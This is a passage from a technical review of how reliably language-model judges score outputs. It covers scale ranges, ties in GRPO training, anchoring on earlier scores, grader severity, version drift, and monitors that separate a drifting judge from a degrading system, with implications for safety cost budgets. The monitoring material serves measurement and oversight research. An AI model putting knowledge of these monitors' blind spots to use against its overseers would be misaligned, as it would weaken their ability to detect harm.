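Agreement was highest overall on the 0-to-5 scale, but its lead over the 0-to-100 scale was small and did not hold for every task. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale for chat answers and on the 0-to-100 scale for sentence similarity. The student panel also switched scales and was slightly less consistent on 0 to 10 than on 0 to 5, while the model panel was slightly more consistent. The students' ratings may therefore explain part of the lower overall agreement on the 0-to-10 scale.

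Toxicity is the task closest to a harm cost, and its results are more encouraging. Li and colleagues compared each model's ratings across the three scales and found an average agreement of 0.949 for toxicity and 0.740 for chat answers. On a typical item, the models' toxicity ratings still differed from the students' by 13% to 15% of the scale. The mean bias could be smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

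Adding points to a rating scale helps only up to a limit. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had seven judges rate chat replies and estimated how much of the variation in measured quality reflected real differences between replies. For naturalness, the share was between 57% and 87% on a three-point scale and between 91% and 95% on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. These figures measure how reliably the judges rank replies, not whether their ratings are too high or too low overall.

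### Repeated ratings and ties

Kim and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. At higher temperatures the same answer can get different ratings even when the scale stays the same. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

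Such noise matters more when comparing two answers than when enforcing a budget, because random errors shrink when many ratings are averaged. If each rating has a random error of about one point, the average of 256 independent ratings is off by only about 0.06. But this assumes that errors in both directions cancel out. An answer that deserves the top score can only be rated too low, so noise near either end of a scale also shifts the average.

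On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges also gave the preferred and the rejected answer the same score in 43% to 69% of pairs, depending on the judge. Scores clustered near the top. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of the largest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

The ten-point scale reduced ties for all twelve judges, to between 23% and 48%, but produced more wrong orderings. Llama 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 61% of pairs, up from 50% on the five-point scale, and the rejected answer higher in 12%, up from 7%. GPT-4 had supplied the preferences, so "wrong" means the judge disagreed with GPT-4.

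### When nearly every answer gets the same score

If a judge gives four answers to the same prompt a 10 each, every score equals the group's average, so GRPO does not reinforce any answer over the others.

Nearly constant scores can be worse than constant ones, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Ratings of 10, 10, 10 and 9 become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and so do ratings of 10, 10, 10 and 0. If the 9 was due to sampling noise, training still penalizes that response as heavily as if it had been rated 0.

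Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, ran into this problem while training a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model used to solve the task. Half of the reward depended on whether the solution passed its tests. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the frozen model's success rate. When they prompted a language model for the quality score, it gave the maximum to 573 of 600 logged samples.

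They prove that such a score adds nothing to the ranking. Let q be the frozen model's success rate with a given piece of reasoning, q₀ its success rate without any, and c the constant quality score. The expected reward is:

$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,c\,(q - q_0) = 0.5\,(1 + c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the factor in front of q is positive. The reward therefore ranks answers by success rate alone, as it would without a judge. On coding benchmarks, the policy trained with this judge solved 51.5% of problems. It solved 52.3% when trained without any quality score, and 54.9% when trained with a scorer that had itself been trained to distinguish good reasoning from flawed reasoning.

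If every answer gets a harm rating of 0, the average cost meets any budget, so the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect. If every answer gets a 3 and the budget is 2.8, the multiplier keeps rising, but the penalty lowers every answer's net score by the same amount, so it gives training no direction in which to reduce the cost.

Finer scores can help with comparisons even when they are less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, and had the judge give either a rating from 0 to 10 or a True-or-False verdict on each criterion. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight training set-ups. They also led to better test scores in 7 of 8 comparisons with the stronger of two judges, but in only 3 of 8 with the weaker one. However, the stronger judge's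 ratings matched the majority judgment of three more capable models less often than its verdicts did. Finer but less accurate scores suit GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, better than they suit a cost limit, which depends on the scores' absolute values.

### Scores from inside the judge

A language model writes a rating by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. Girrbach and colleagues used these probabilities directly, which removes the randomness of the pick and most of the ties. Their probability-weighted score multiplies each rating k by its probability p(k) and adds the results:

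$$S = \sum_k k\,p(k)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.4. Other methods tested include the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether an answer is good, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on the judge's internal activations.

Across ten sets of paired answers, probability-weighted scores raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1, a model trained for judging. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy fell from 74% to 64%. A probe on the same model reached 78%, so its activations held information that was missing from its rating probabilities. On benchmarks of single answers, probability-weighted scores correlated with human or GPT-4 ratings about as well as the models' ordinary ratings did. The probability of "yes" did worse because it was usually close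 to 0 or 1. *Safety as a Budget* uses this kind of probability as its cost, and a cost that is nearly always close to 0 or 1 works much like a pass-or-fail verdict.

Girrbach and colleagues argue that the calibration problem is solved because developers can freely shift and stretch these scores without changing their order. But a budget requires the correct shift, and developers can't find it from accuracy or correlation; they need answers that already have trusted scores.

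### Moving a budget to another scale

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate the answers of eight models on six of the ranges. The average ratings changed with the range, but the order of the models stayed the same on both benchmarks, a set of mathematics problems and Arena-Hard.

A cost limit would not have kept the same meaning across these rating scales. This is an inference from the studies' figures, because the studies rated quality, not harm, and none of them trained a policy under a cost limit. Suppose a developer defines an answer's cost as the number of points it falls short of the maximum, and limits the average cost to 1.5 on the 0-to-5 scale. GPT-4o-mini's answers to Arena-Hard have a converted average of 71.3, or about 3.6 out of 5, so their average cost is about 1.4, which is within the limit.

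The developer now switches to the 0-to-10 scale and doubles the budget to 3, as the conversion formula requires. The same judge rates the same answers 6.72 out of 10 on average, which converts to 67.2. Their cost is 3.28, which exceeds the budget. With a step size of 0.5, the multiplier would rise by 0.14 at the next update, even though the answers had not changed. If the 4.1-point gap between the scales stayed the same during training, the new budget would be as strict as a budget of about 1.3 on the old scale.

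The gap between scales depends on the answers being rated, so adding 4.1 points to every converted score would not correct the budget in general. Between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-10 scales, the average fell by 4.2 points for GPT-5-mini's answers and by 2.4 for those of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models. On the range from 0.74 to 1.48, the pattern reversed, and GPT-5-mini's average fell by 7.2 points while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 12.3. Training changes the quality of a policy's answers, so a correction measured at the start may be wrong by the end. Harm ratings add further uncertainty, because most answers would score near the bottom of the scale, and these experiments mainly show what happens near the top.

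## Earlier scores in the prompt shift new ratings

A judge can rate the same answer differently when the range of the scale changes or when the prompt already contains a score. Psychologists call the influence of an earlier number anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

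### The same text with and without a history

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model judges react similarly. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write one answer for each of 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The answers were competent but not exceptional, and stayed the same throughout the experiment.

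Eight other models rated the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt included no history in the first condition and described the text as a revision in the second. In the third, it also included an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from the range below the pass mark. They did not tell the models that the score was random. Each model rated each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted ratings, 185,271 were usable.

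The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average rating | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

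Ratings from the two larger Llama models hardly changed, and their changes in acceptance were within the margin of error. Across all judges, ratings fell by 0.05 points for code review and by 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of text. Ratings also fell by an average of 0.23 points where a judge's average without a history was between 3.0 and 4.5, so the result isn't explained by ratings close to 5 having more room to fall than to rise.

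The design can't show how much of the shift came from the earlier score itself, because the score always appeared with an attempt number. A judge that reads "attempt 4" might give a text a lower rating just because the text seems to have failed three times. Separating the two effects would require a prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of the score. The earlier scores were also always below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise the next rating.

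### A small shift near the cut-off

Suppose the pass mark is 4.0 and 20 of 100 answers have ratings between 4.0 and 4.4. Lowering every rating by 0.41 moves the average by only 8% of the scale, but it makes all 20 answers fail. If no answers had ratings in that range, the same shift would not change which answers pass. This is probably why a shift of 0.072 points reduced the number of texts Gemma-2-9B accepted by more than a much larger shift did for Llama-3.2-3B.

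*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives a rule for how many verdicts change when other material in the prompt pushes some scores up and others down. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, material that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores changes 4.5% of verdicts, and material that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a violation rate, but the shifts Kapetanovic and colleagues found were mostly in one direction.

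### Whether the value of the score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues also examined the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to the first digit of its rating. They tested one creative-writing text without a rating history and with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Without a history, 5 had a probability of 0.926 and 4 had 0.074. With a history, nearly all the probability moved to 4, whichever earlier score the prompt contained. The average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when it gave the attempt number and score.

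Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed no material shift. GPT-4.1 also departed from the pattern on a summary, whose rating rose by 0.267 points for each extra point in the earlier score. At that rate, an earlier score of 3.9 gives a rating nearly 0.8 points higher than an earlier score of 1.0. That difference is larger than the average shift of 0.429 on the same text, so the value of the earlier score mattered a great deal for this summary.

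The summary was also used to test two remedies: instructing the judge to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring, and warning it to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Instruction | Rating without history | Rating with history | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

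Neither instruction reduced the shift, and step-by-step analysis made it larger. The warning stopped the rating from following the value of the earlier score, but including any history still lowered the rating. Both instructions also raised the rating when there was no history. A developer who adds a warning to a judge's prompt therefore changes the level of its scores, and may need to reset the budget. These results come from one judge and one text, so the remedies might work in other cases.

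### Wrong labels on real messages

The next test used 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with its rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 relabelled those 222, it corrected 21.6% if the prompt left out the classifier's wrong label, but only 11.3% if the prompt included it.

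The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. When Kapetanovic and colleagues put a randomly chosen wrong label for each of these in the prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without a history, it switched 17 to the wrong label given in the prompt.

The warning worked better here than on the summary. Accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% with and without the wrong label, although 7 of 163 correct answers still changed to that label. On the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled, the wrong label reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning. Every earlier label in the test was wrong, so the results measure the harm from wrong labels but not any benefit from correct ones.

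### How old scores can enter a training loop

A judge's prompt can include earlier scores when a policy revises its answer after feedback and the judge rates the new version in the same conversation. Earlier scores are also present when a developer saves money by putting several answers or criteria into one prompt, because the judge generates each score after the previous ones. If each answer gets a new prompt that contains only the question, the answer and the criterion, the judge has no earlier scores in its context.

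Xie and Alanwar had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 student answers for correctness, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. Rearranging the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of verdicts. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4% of them.

Tests of ranking would barely have detected this. On the harm task, Gemma-4 ranked the comments slightly better in batches, scoring 0.835 compared with 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing. But the share of comments it flagged as harmful fell from 49% to 31%. If a budget limited that share, switching to batches would make safety appear much better even though the outputs hadn't changed.

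To find out what caused the effect, Xie and Alanwar stopped the judge just before a verdict and edited the text that came before it. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping all the judged texts the same, changed 7% to 23% of the verdicts that followed. Replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%.

Averaging does not remove the problem. After a majority vote over fifteen random batches, 8% to 18% of verdicts still differed from the judge's single-item verdicts. In some cases, the batch majority agreed with people more often than the single-item verdicts did. For a budget, the main requirement is to use the judge the same way during training as when the budget's level was checked. Xie and Alanwar recommend one item per prompt for ambiguous material, with the shared instructions cached to recover most of the cost.

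The direction of the effect is hard to predict. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, and repeated this with the proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. This is the opposite of anchoring, which would make a verdict more like the one before it. The other two judges showed the same tendency in a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each proposal.

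Zhang and colleagues, who used judges in GRPO training, found that checking several criteria in one call made a small judge more permissive but changed a larger judge much less. *AMEL* (2026) put 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of them the same, before a test item and reports that their effect did not grow with the number of verdicts.

Some training methods deliberately show earlier labels to the scoring model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. During training, a language model scores about 13 solutions in one prompt, with the proposed labels for earlier solutions included as it scores later ones. The trained model found errors better than the same language model did when it judged each solution separately. But the joint score could also become very high when every solution had the same label, such as "no errors",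 so the method needs a penalty for when too many labels fall into such a pattern.

### A scored example as a remedy

A number in the prompt can also be useful if the developer chooses it. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) showed the judge another question with an answer and its score before asking it to rate a new answer. The example was meant to give the judge a fixed point on the 1-to-10 scale. They tested this on 1,753 questions with four answers each, and counted the judge as correct only if it scored the best answer above the other three.

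With one rating per answer, GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time without an example. Examples raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, and a bad answer shown with its score helped most. The smaller gains are within the margin of error. An example from a different category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, which suggests that examples help the judge use the scale rather than teach it about the subject.

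The benefit of including an example disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight ratings per answer. Accuracy was 81.5% without an example and between 81.0% and 81.7% with one. The example that did best with one rating raised the cost from 5.0 to 5.6 times that of a single rating. A one-sentence criterion suited to the category cost less than that example, at 5.3 times a single rating, and reached 83.6% accuracy.

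Examples can also raise a judge's agreement with reference labels on one criterion and lower it on another. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a small test with 44 cases, five labelled examples per criterion raised the agreement of three small judges by 5 to 12 points. A fourth judge showed no overall gain, but its agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another.

Lail and Markham measured only whether the best answer came first, so their results do not show how an example changes the level of the scores. They also picked a new example for each question and took its score from a single call to the judge, which adds noise. For a budget, it would be safer to use the same example, with a trusted score, in every prompt and measure the judge's mean bias with that example in place.

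### Other answers in view

Judges can react to other answers even when the prompt contains no scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the truthfulness of answers to factual questions from 1 to 5. Each judge rated the same answer twice, once with the answer shown by itself and once with the supposed opinions of six named people added. These opinions were all right, all wrong or evenly divided.

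On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six were right and lower when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no effect. On two other sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B behaved like Mistral-7B. A correction measured on one judge or set of questions may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

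These effect sizes are in a statistical model's units, not rating points, so they can't be converted directly into a cost. The model also has no term for a shift that stays the same whatever the six people think, so the estimates would not show it if reading other answers made a judge uniformly harsher.

Some additions to the prompt, such as the correct answer, improve ratings. When Guerra and colleagues gave four of the judges the correct answer and asked them to check for agreement with it, the average rating of known correct answers rose from 3.91 to 4.90, and the average for known wrong answers fell from 2.32 to 1.60. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also recommends including a reference answer that deserves full marks. Reference answers work best for factual questions. Many requests that raise safety concerns have no single correct answer to include.

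### The shift compared with a budget

Suppose the cost is again the number of points missing from the maximum of 5, now divided by 5, and the budget for the average cost is 0.10. GPT-4.1's shift of 0.411 points is 0.082 on the cost scale, or 82% of the budget. A policy with an average cost of 0.05 would appear to have a cost of 0.132, and the multiplier would rise as though the answers had become worse. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's shift of 0.706 points is 0.141 on the same scale, more than the entire budget.

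Kapetanovic and colleagues measured ratings of quality, not harm, and did not train a policy, so their experiment does not show whether earlier scores would distort a harm constraint. On a harm scale, where low numbers are good, a low earlier score might pull the next rating down and make a harmful answer look safer. The multiplier would then fall when it should rise. A developer can avoid this risk by leaving earlier scores out of the prompt.

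## An audit of essay graders: strict judges and changed versions

A judge can score too harshly even when its prompt contains no earlier scores. Education researchers have studied this tendency, called severity, in human examiners for about a century. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies these researchers' methods to language models that grade student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit by writing down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

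The 2,377 essays come from two collections. The main one has 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM awards up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills, for a maximum of 1,000. Each of these essays has one human score from evaluators on essay-correction websites. The other 1,400 essays are in English, and two trained people scored each one.

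Twelve judges, built on models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, scored every Portuguese essay three times. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, during the study, so eleven judges scored the English essays. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

### Separating severity from quality

If one judge gives an average of 520 and another gives 700, the lower average may come from a harsher judge or from worse essays. Here every judge scored the same essays, so any difference between their averages comes from the judges. When judges score different but overlapping sets of essays, researchers need a statistical model to separate the two causes. Sunkavalli used the many-facet Rasch model, which in slightly simplified form is:

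$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

P_k is the probability that the judge gives a particular score for one skill, such as 160, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the next lower score, 120. The essay's quality θ raises the odds of the higher score. The judge's severity α, the skill's difficulty δ and the difficulty τ_k of that step on the scale all lower them.

When two judges score the same skill in the same essay, θ, δ and τ_k are the same for both, so subtracting one judge's equation from the other's leaves only the difference in severity. When one judge scores two essays, the same subtraction removes the judge's severity, α, and leaves the difference in quality. These comparisons determine only differences, because adding 1 to every θ and every α would leave the equations' results unchanged. Sunkavalli therefore set the severity of the human scores to zero and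 measured the judges' severity relative to it.

Suppose the human evaluators would be equally likely to give an essay 120 or 160 for a skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6's severity of 2.34 reduces the odds of the higher score to about 1 to 10, so when it gives one of those two scores, it would give 160 about 9% of the time.

The model assumes that the five skill scores are independent given quality and severity, but the judges' scores violated this assumption. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a description and checks its conclusions against the raw averages, which rank the judges in the same order.

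### What a correlation misses

The table shows six of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average score minus human average | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient and harshest judges are 219 points apart on the same essays. A correlation can't show this gap because it compares each score with the judge's own average. If a judge takes 189 points off every essay, its average also falls by 189, so each essay's distance from the average stays the same. A developer who chose the judge with the highest correlation would pick Opus 4.6, whose average is 147 points below the human average.

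The gap directly affects whether a policy appears to stay within its budget. Suppose the cost is the share of the 1,000 points that an answer misses, and the budget is 0.45. If people would give a policy's answers an average of 600, their true cost is 0.40. A judge as lenient as Llama 3.3 would put the cost at 0.37, and the multiplier would fall, while a judge as harsh as Sonnet 4.6 would put it at 0.589, and the multiplier would rise by about 0.07 per update at a step size of 0.5. This is an inference from the audit's figures, since Sunkavalli did not train a policy.

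On the English essays, the averages of the two trained human raters differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. The extremes of eleven judges will usually be further apart than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation for the judges was still 8 to 15 times as large.

Language models that judge harm can have the same problem. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models rated social-media comments for hatefulness, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. A scale built from the models' ratings still ordered the comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.916). Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily. Switching to a more capable judge could therefore lower the measured cost of the same outputs.

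Severity also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge of the English essays, but three other judges were harsher than it was on the Portuguese ones. When Sunkavalli reworded the prompt, the judges kept nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese but not in English.

Severity can vary with the quality of the text. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Chance in the human scores exaggerates this pattern, because some essays reach the top fifth only through a generous score, and a second score would usually be lower. On the English essays, Sunkavalli removed this effect by grouping essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater's. The judges were still more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones on two of the four sets, but one set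 showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse. If a judge's severity varies in this way, its mean bias can change as a policy improves.

### When the version changes

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges to measure scale drift, a change over time in the score a judge gives to the same output.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
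| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To rule out chance, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the signs of the score differences many times and recorded the largest shift among the five pairs each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of these random largest shifts. The direction is unpredictable even within one product line. The Sonnet judge became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. All the judges ran on a hosted service, so changes in the hosting software may account for part of the shifts.

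In four of the five pairs, severity changed and so did agreement with human scores, on a standard measure that penalizes large disagreements. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. In the fifth pair, Llama, the average fell by 71 points without a clear change in agreement. Even a change in agreement doesn't show the direction or size of the shift in severity, and a developer needs both to correct a budget.

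Another pre-registered test was whether correcting for severity changes which judge agrees best with people. Some judges swapped places in the ranking, but the largest swap was well within what chance could produce. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible.

Sunkavalli also examined whether a judge's general impression of an essay influences the five skill scores it gives. In the pre-registered comparison, this effect appeared somewhat stronger in the judges than in people, but a later comparison on the same essays did not support that difference. Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the effect in the cheaper judges.

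OpenAI gives a related warning in an August update on GPT-5.6. The graders and other measurement details in its safety tests change over time, so readers should generally not compare the latest scores directly with those in earlier reports.

### More calls do not remove severity

Repeated scores from the same judge for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three calls reduces this random error to about 25 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 4. Sonnet 4.6 would still score the essays 189 points too low on average, because that error is present in every call.

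Averaging also doesn't remove a judge's disagreements about particular essays. A judge may consistently overrate one essay and underrate another, and in the audit this variation had a standard deviation of about 59 points. On the English essays, Sunkavalli used the differences between the two trained raters as a human benchmark for the judges' errors. Even with three calls per essay, the best judge beat this benchmark on only one of the four sets.

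Majority votes have the same weakness. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked a small Qwen3 model to choose the better of two answers. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2%. The model mostly repeated its mistakes, so the extra votes added little information.

### Correcting the level with human scores

Correcting scores with a reference set can remove much of the error that averaging leaves. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average gap from the human scores on a small set of essays, then subtracted that gap from the judge's scores on other essays. These tests were not part of the pre-registered plan.

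Before correction, the root-mean-square error across the judges, which gives large errors extra weight, was 191 points. It fell to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first few dozen essays. Fitting a straight line, which can stretch the scale as well as shift it, reduced the error to 154 points with 100 essays.

The effect was much larger at a pass mark of 600. Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays reduced wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. That still left 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, so Sunkavalli considers none of the judges fit to make such decisions alone.

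The result looks better for a limit on the failure rate, because wrongful fails and wrongful passes offset each other. Nova Lite's failure rate was 55 percentage points too high before the correction and about 6 points too low afterwards. The remaining error is still as large as many such limits, or larger. A developer who limits a failure rate should therefore check that rate as well as the average score.

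The disagreement that remained after calibration was mainly about particular essays, although errors in the single human scores contribute too. Subtracting the same number from every score cannot fix this, because it leaves the judge's ranking of the essays unchanged.

The same method corrects for a change of model version. Without correction, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would make a group of students appear to have declined by 133 points. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 essays, the apparent decline averaged 0.1 points, and 95% of simulated corrections were within 13 points of the right value.

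### A monitor with twenty essays

A developer first has to notice that the version has changed. Sunkavalli's monitor scores the same essays with the old and new versions, three times each, and tests whether the average difference is zero. Comparing the two versions on the same essays cancels out differences in essay quality.

With 20 essays, the monitor detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time and gave a false alarm in 4% to 6% of tests without a version change. It could not reliably detect the 19-point change between the Opus versions. The standard deviation of the score differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the version pairs, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, about as large as the Opus change. With 100 essays, the monitor detected the Opus change 99% of the time.

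The right size for a reference set therefore depends on the budget. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 19 points is 0.019, which hardly matters for a budget of 0.45 but is nearly a fifth of a budget of 0.10.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Companies also use judges to monitor AI products and raise an alarm when the average score falls. The score may fall because the product has become worse or because the judge has become harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a monitor to distinguish the two.

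A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger judge scores about 30% of them. The main monitor uses both sets of scores to detect a drop in quality. After every fifth output, the stronger judge also re-scores an item drawn at random from a reference set of 200 items with fixed human labels. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so a change in the average gap between the stronger judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

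The reference monitor works like a series of bets that the gap has fallen below g₀, its average at the start. The monitor begins with a stake of 1 and, after each re-scored item, multiplies the stake by 1 + b(g₀ − g), where g is the new gap and b is the size of the bet. A separate stake uses g − g₀ to bet that the gap has risen.

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and each stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Five criteria and two directions give ten stakes, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%. This limit holds no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it.

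If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system has changed. If the reference monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs after the main alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed. The second verdict also applies when both the system and the judge have changed, because a changed judge's scores are poor evidence about the system.

Li tested the method on assistant answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated runs per condition. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. In one real change of judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. In the other, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. Li simulated a worse system by replacing some of its outputs with bad ones.

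| What changed | Correct verdicts, answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| System became worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| More lenient model as judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt and worse system | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The lenient model is an easy test of attribution because it raises scores, and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowers the scores of a healthy system. In those runs, the monitor waited up to 300 outputs after a main alarm for the reference alarm. With a wait of only 50 outputs, it wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 29 of the 120 runs on assistant answers, compared with 10 when the wait was 300.

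The reference monitor also has to be fast enough. In a test with only 50 reference items, re-scored after every twentieth output, Li simulated a harsher judge by lowering its scores by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. The main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the reference monitor did. When only the judge had changed, the method wrongly identified the system as the source of the change in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

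Li also tested a common alternative, a statistical test at the 5% level repeated after every new reference score. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on answers and 67% of runs on summaries. Repeating the test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 64% with 20 independent tests.

The method assumes that the human labels remain valid. If the standard for a good answer changes, the gap may change even though the judge has not. New labels also need checking, since human raters' severity can drift, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes. The reference monitor pools all topics, so it may miss a judge that has become harsher on only one topic, such as code.

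### Shifts that one correction cannot repair

Some version changes affect more than the average rating. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer models as judges of research proposals and found that the newer ones were not always stricter, contrary to a common assumption. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

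Gemma 4 was only slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on average, and the difference could be due to chance. But it was much stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient on those they had rated highest. Correcting all its ratings by the same amount would therefore move one group's ratings in the wrong direction.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments about each one. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores. A calibration map cannot distinguish between outputs that received the same score.

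Zhang and Yang therefore recommend testing a new judge on a reference set before using it. If most scores are identical, the developer should not use the judge. If the order of the scores has changed, the developer should re-score the old outputs with the new judge or keep the old judge. Correcting the level of the scores is enough only if their order is intact.

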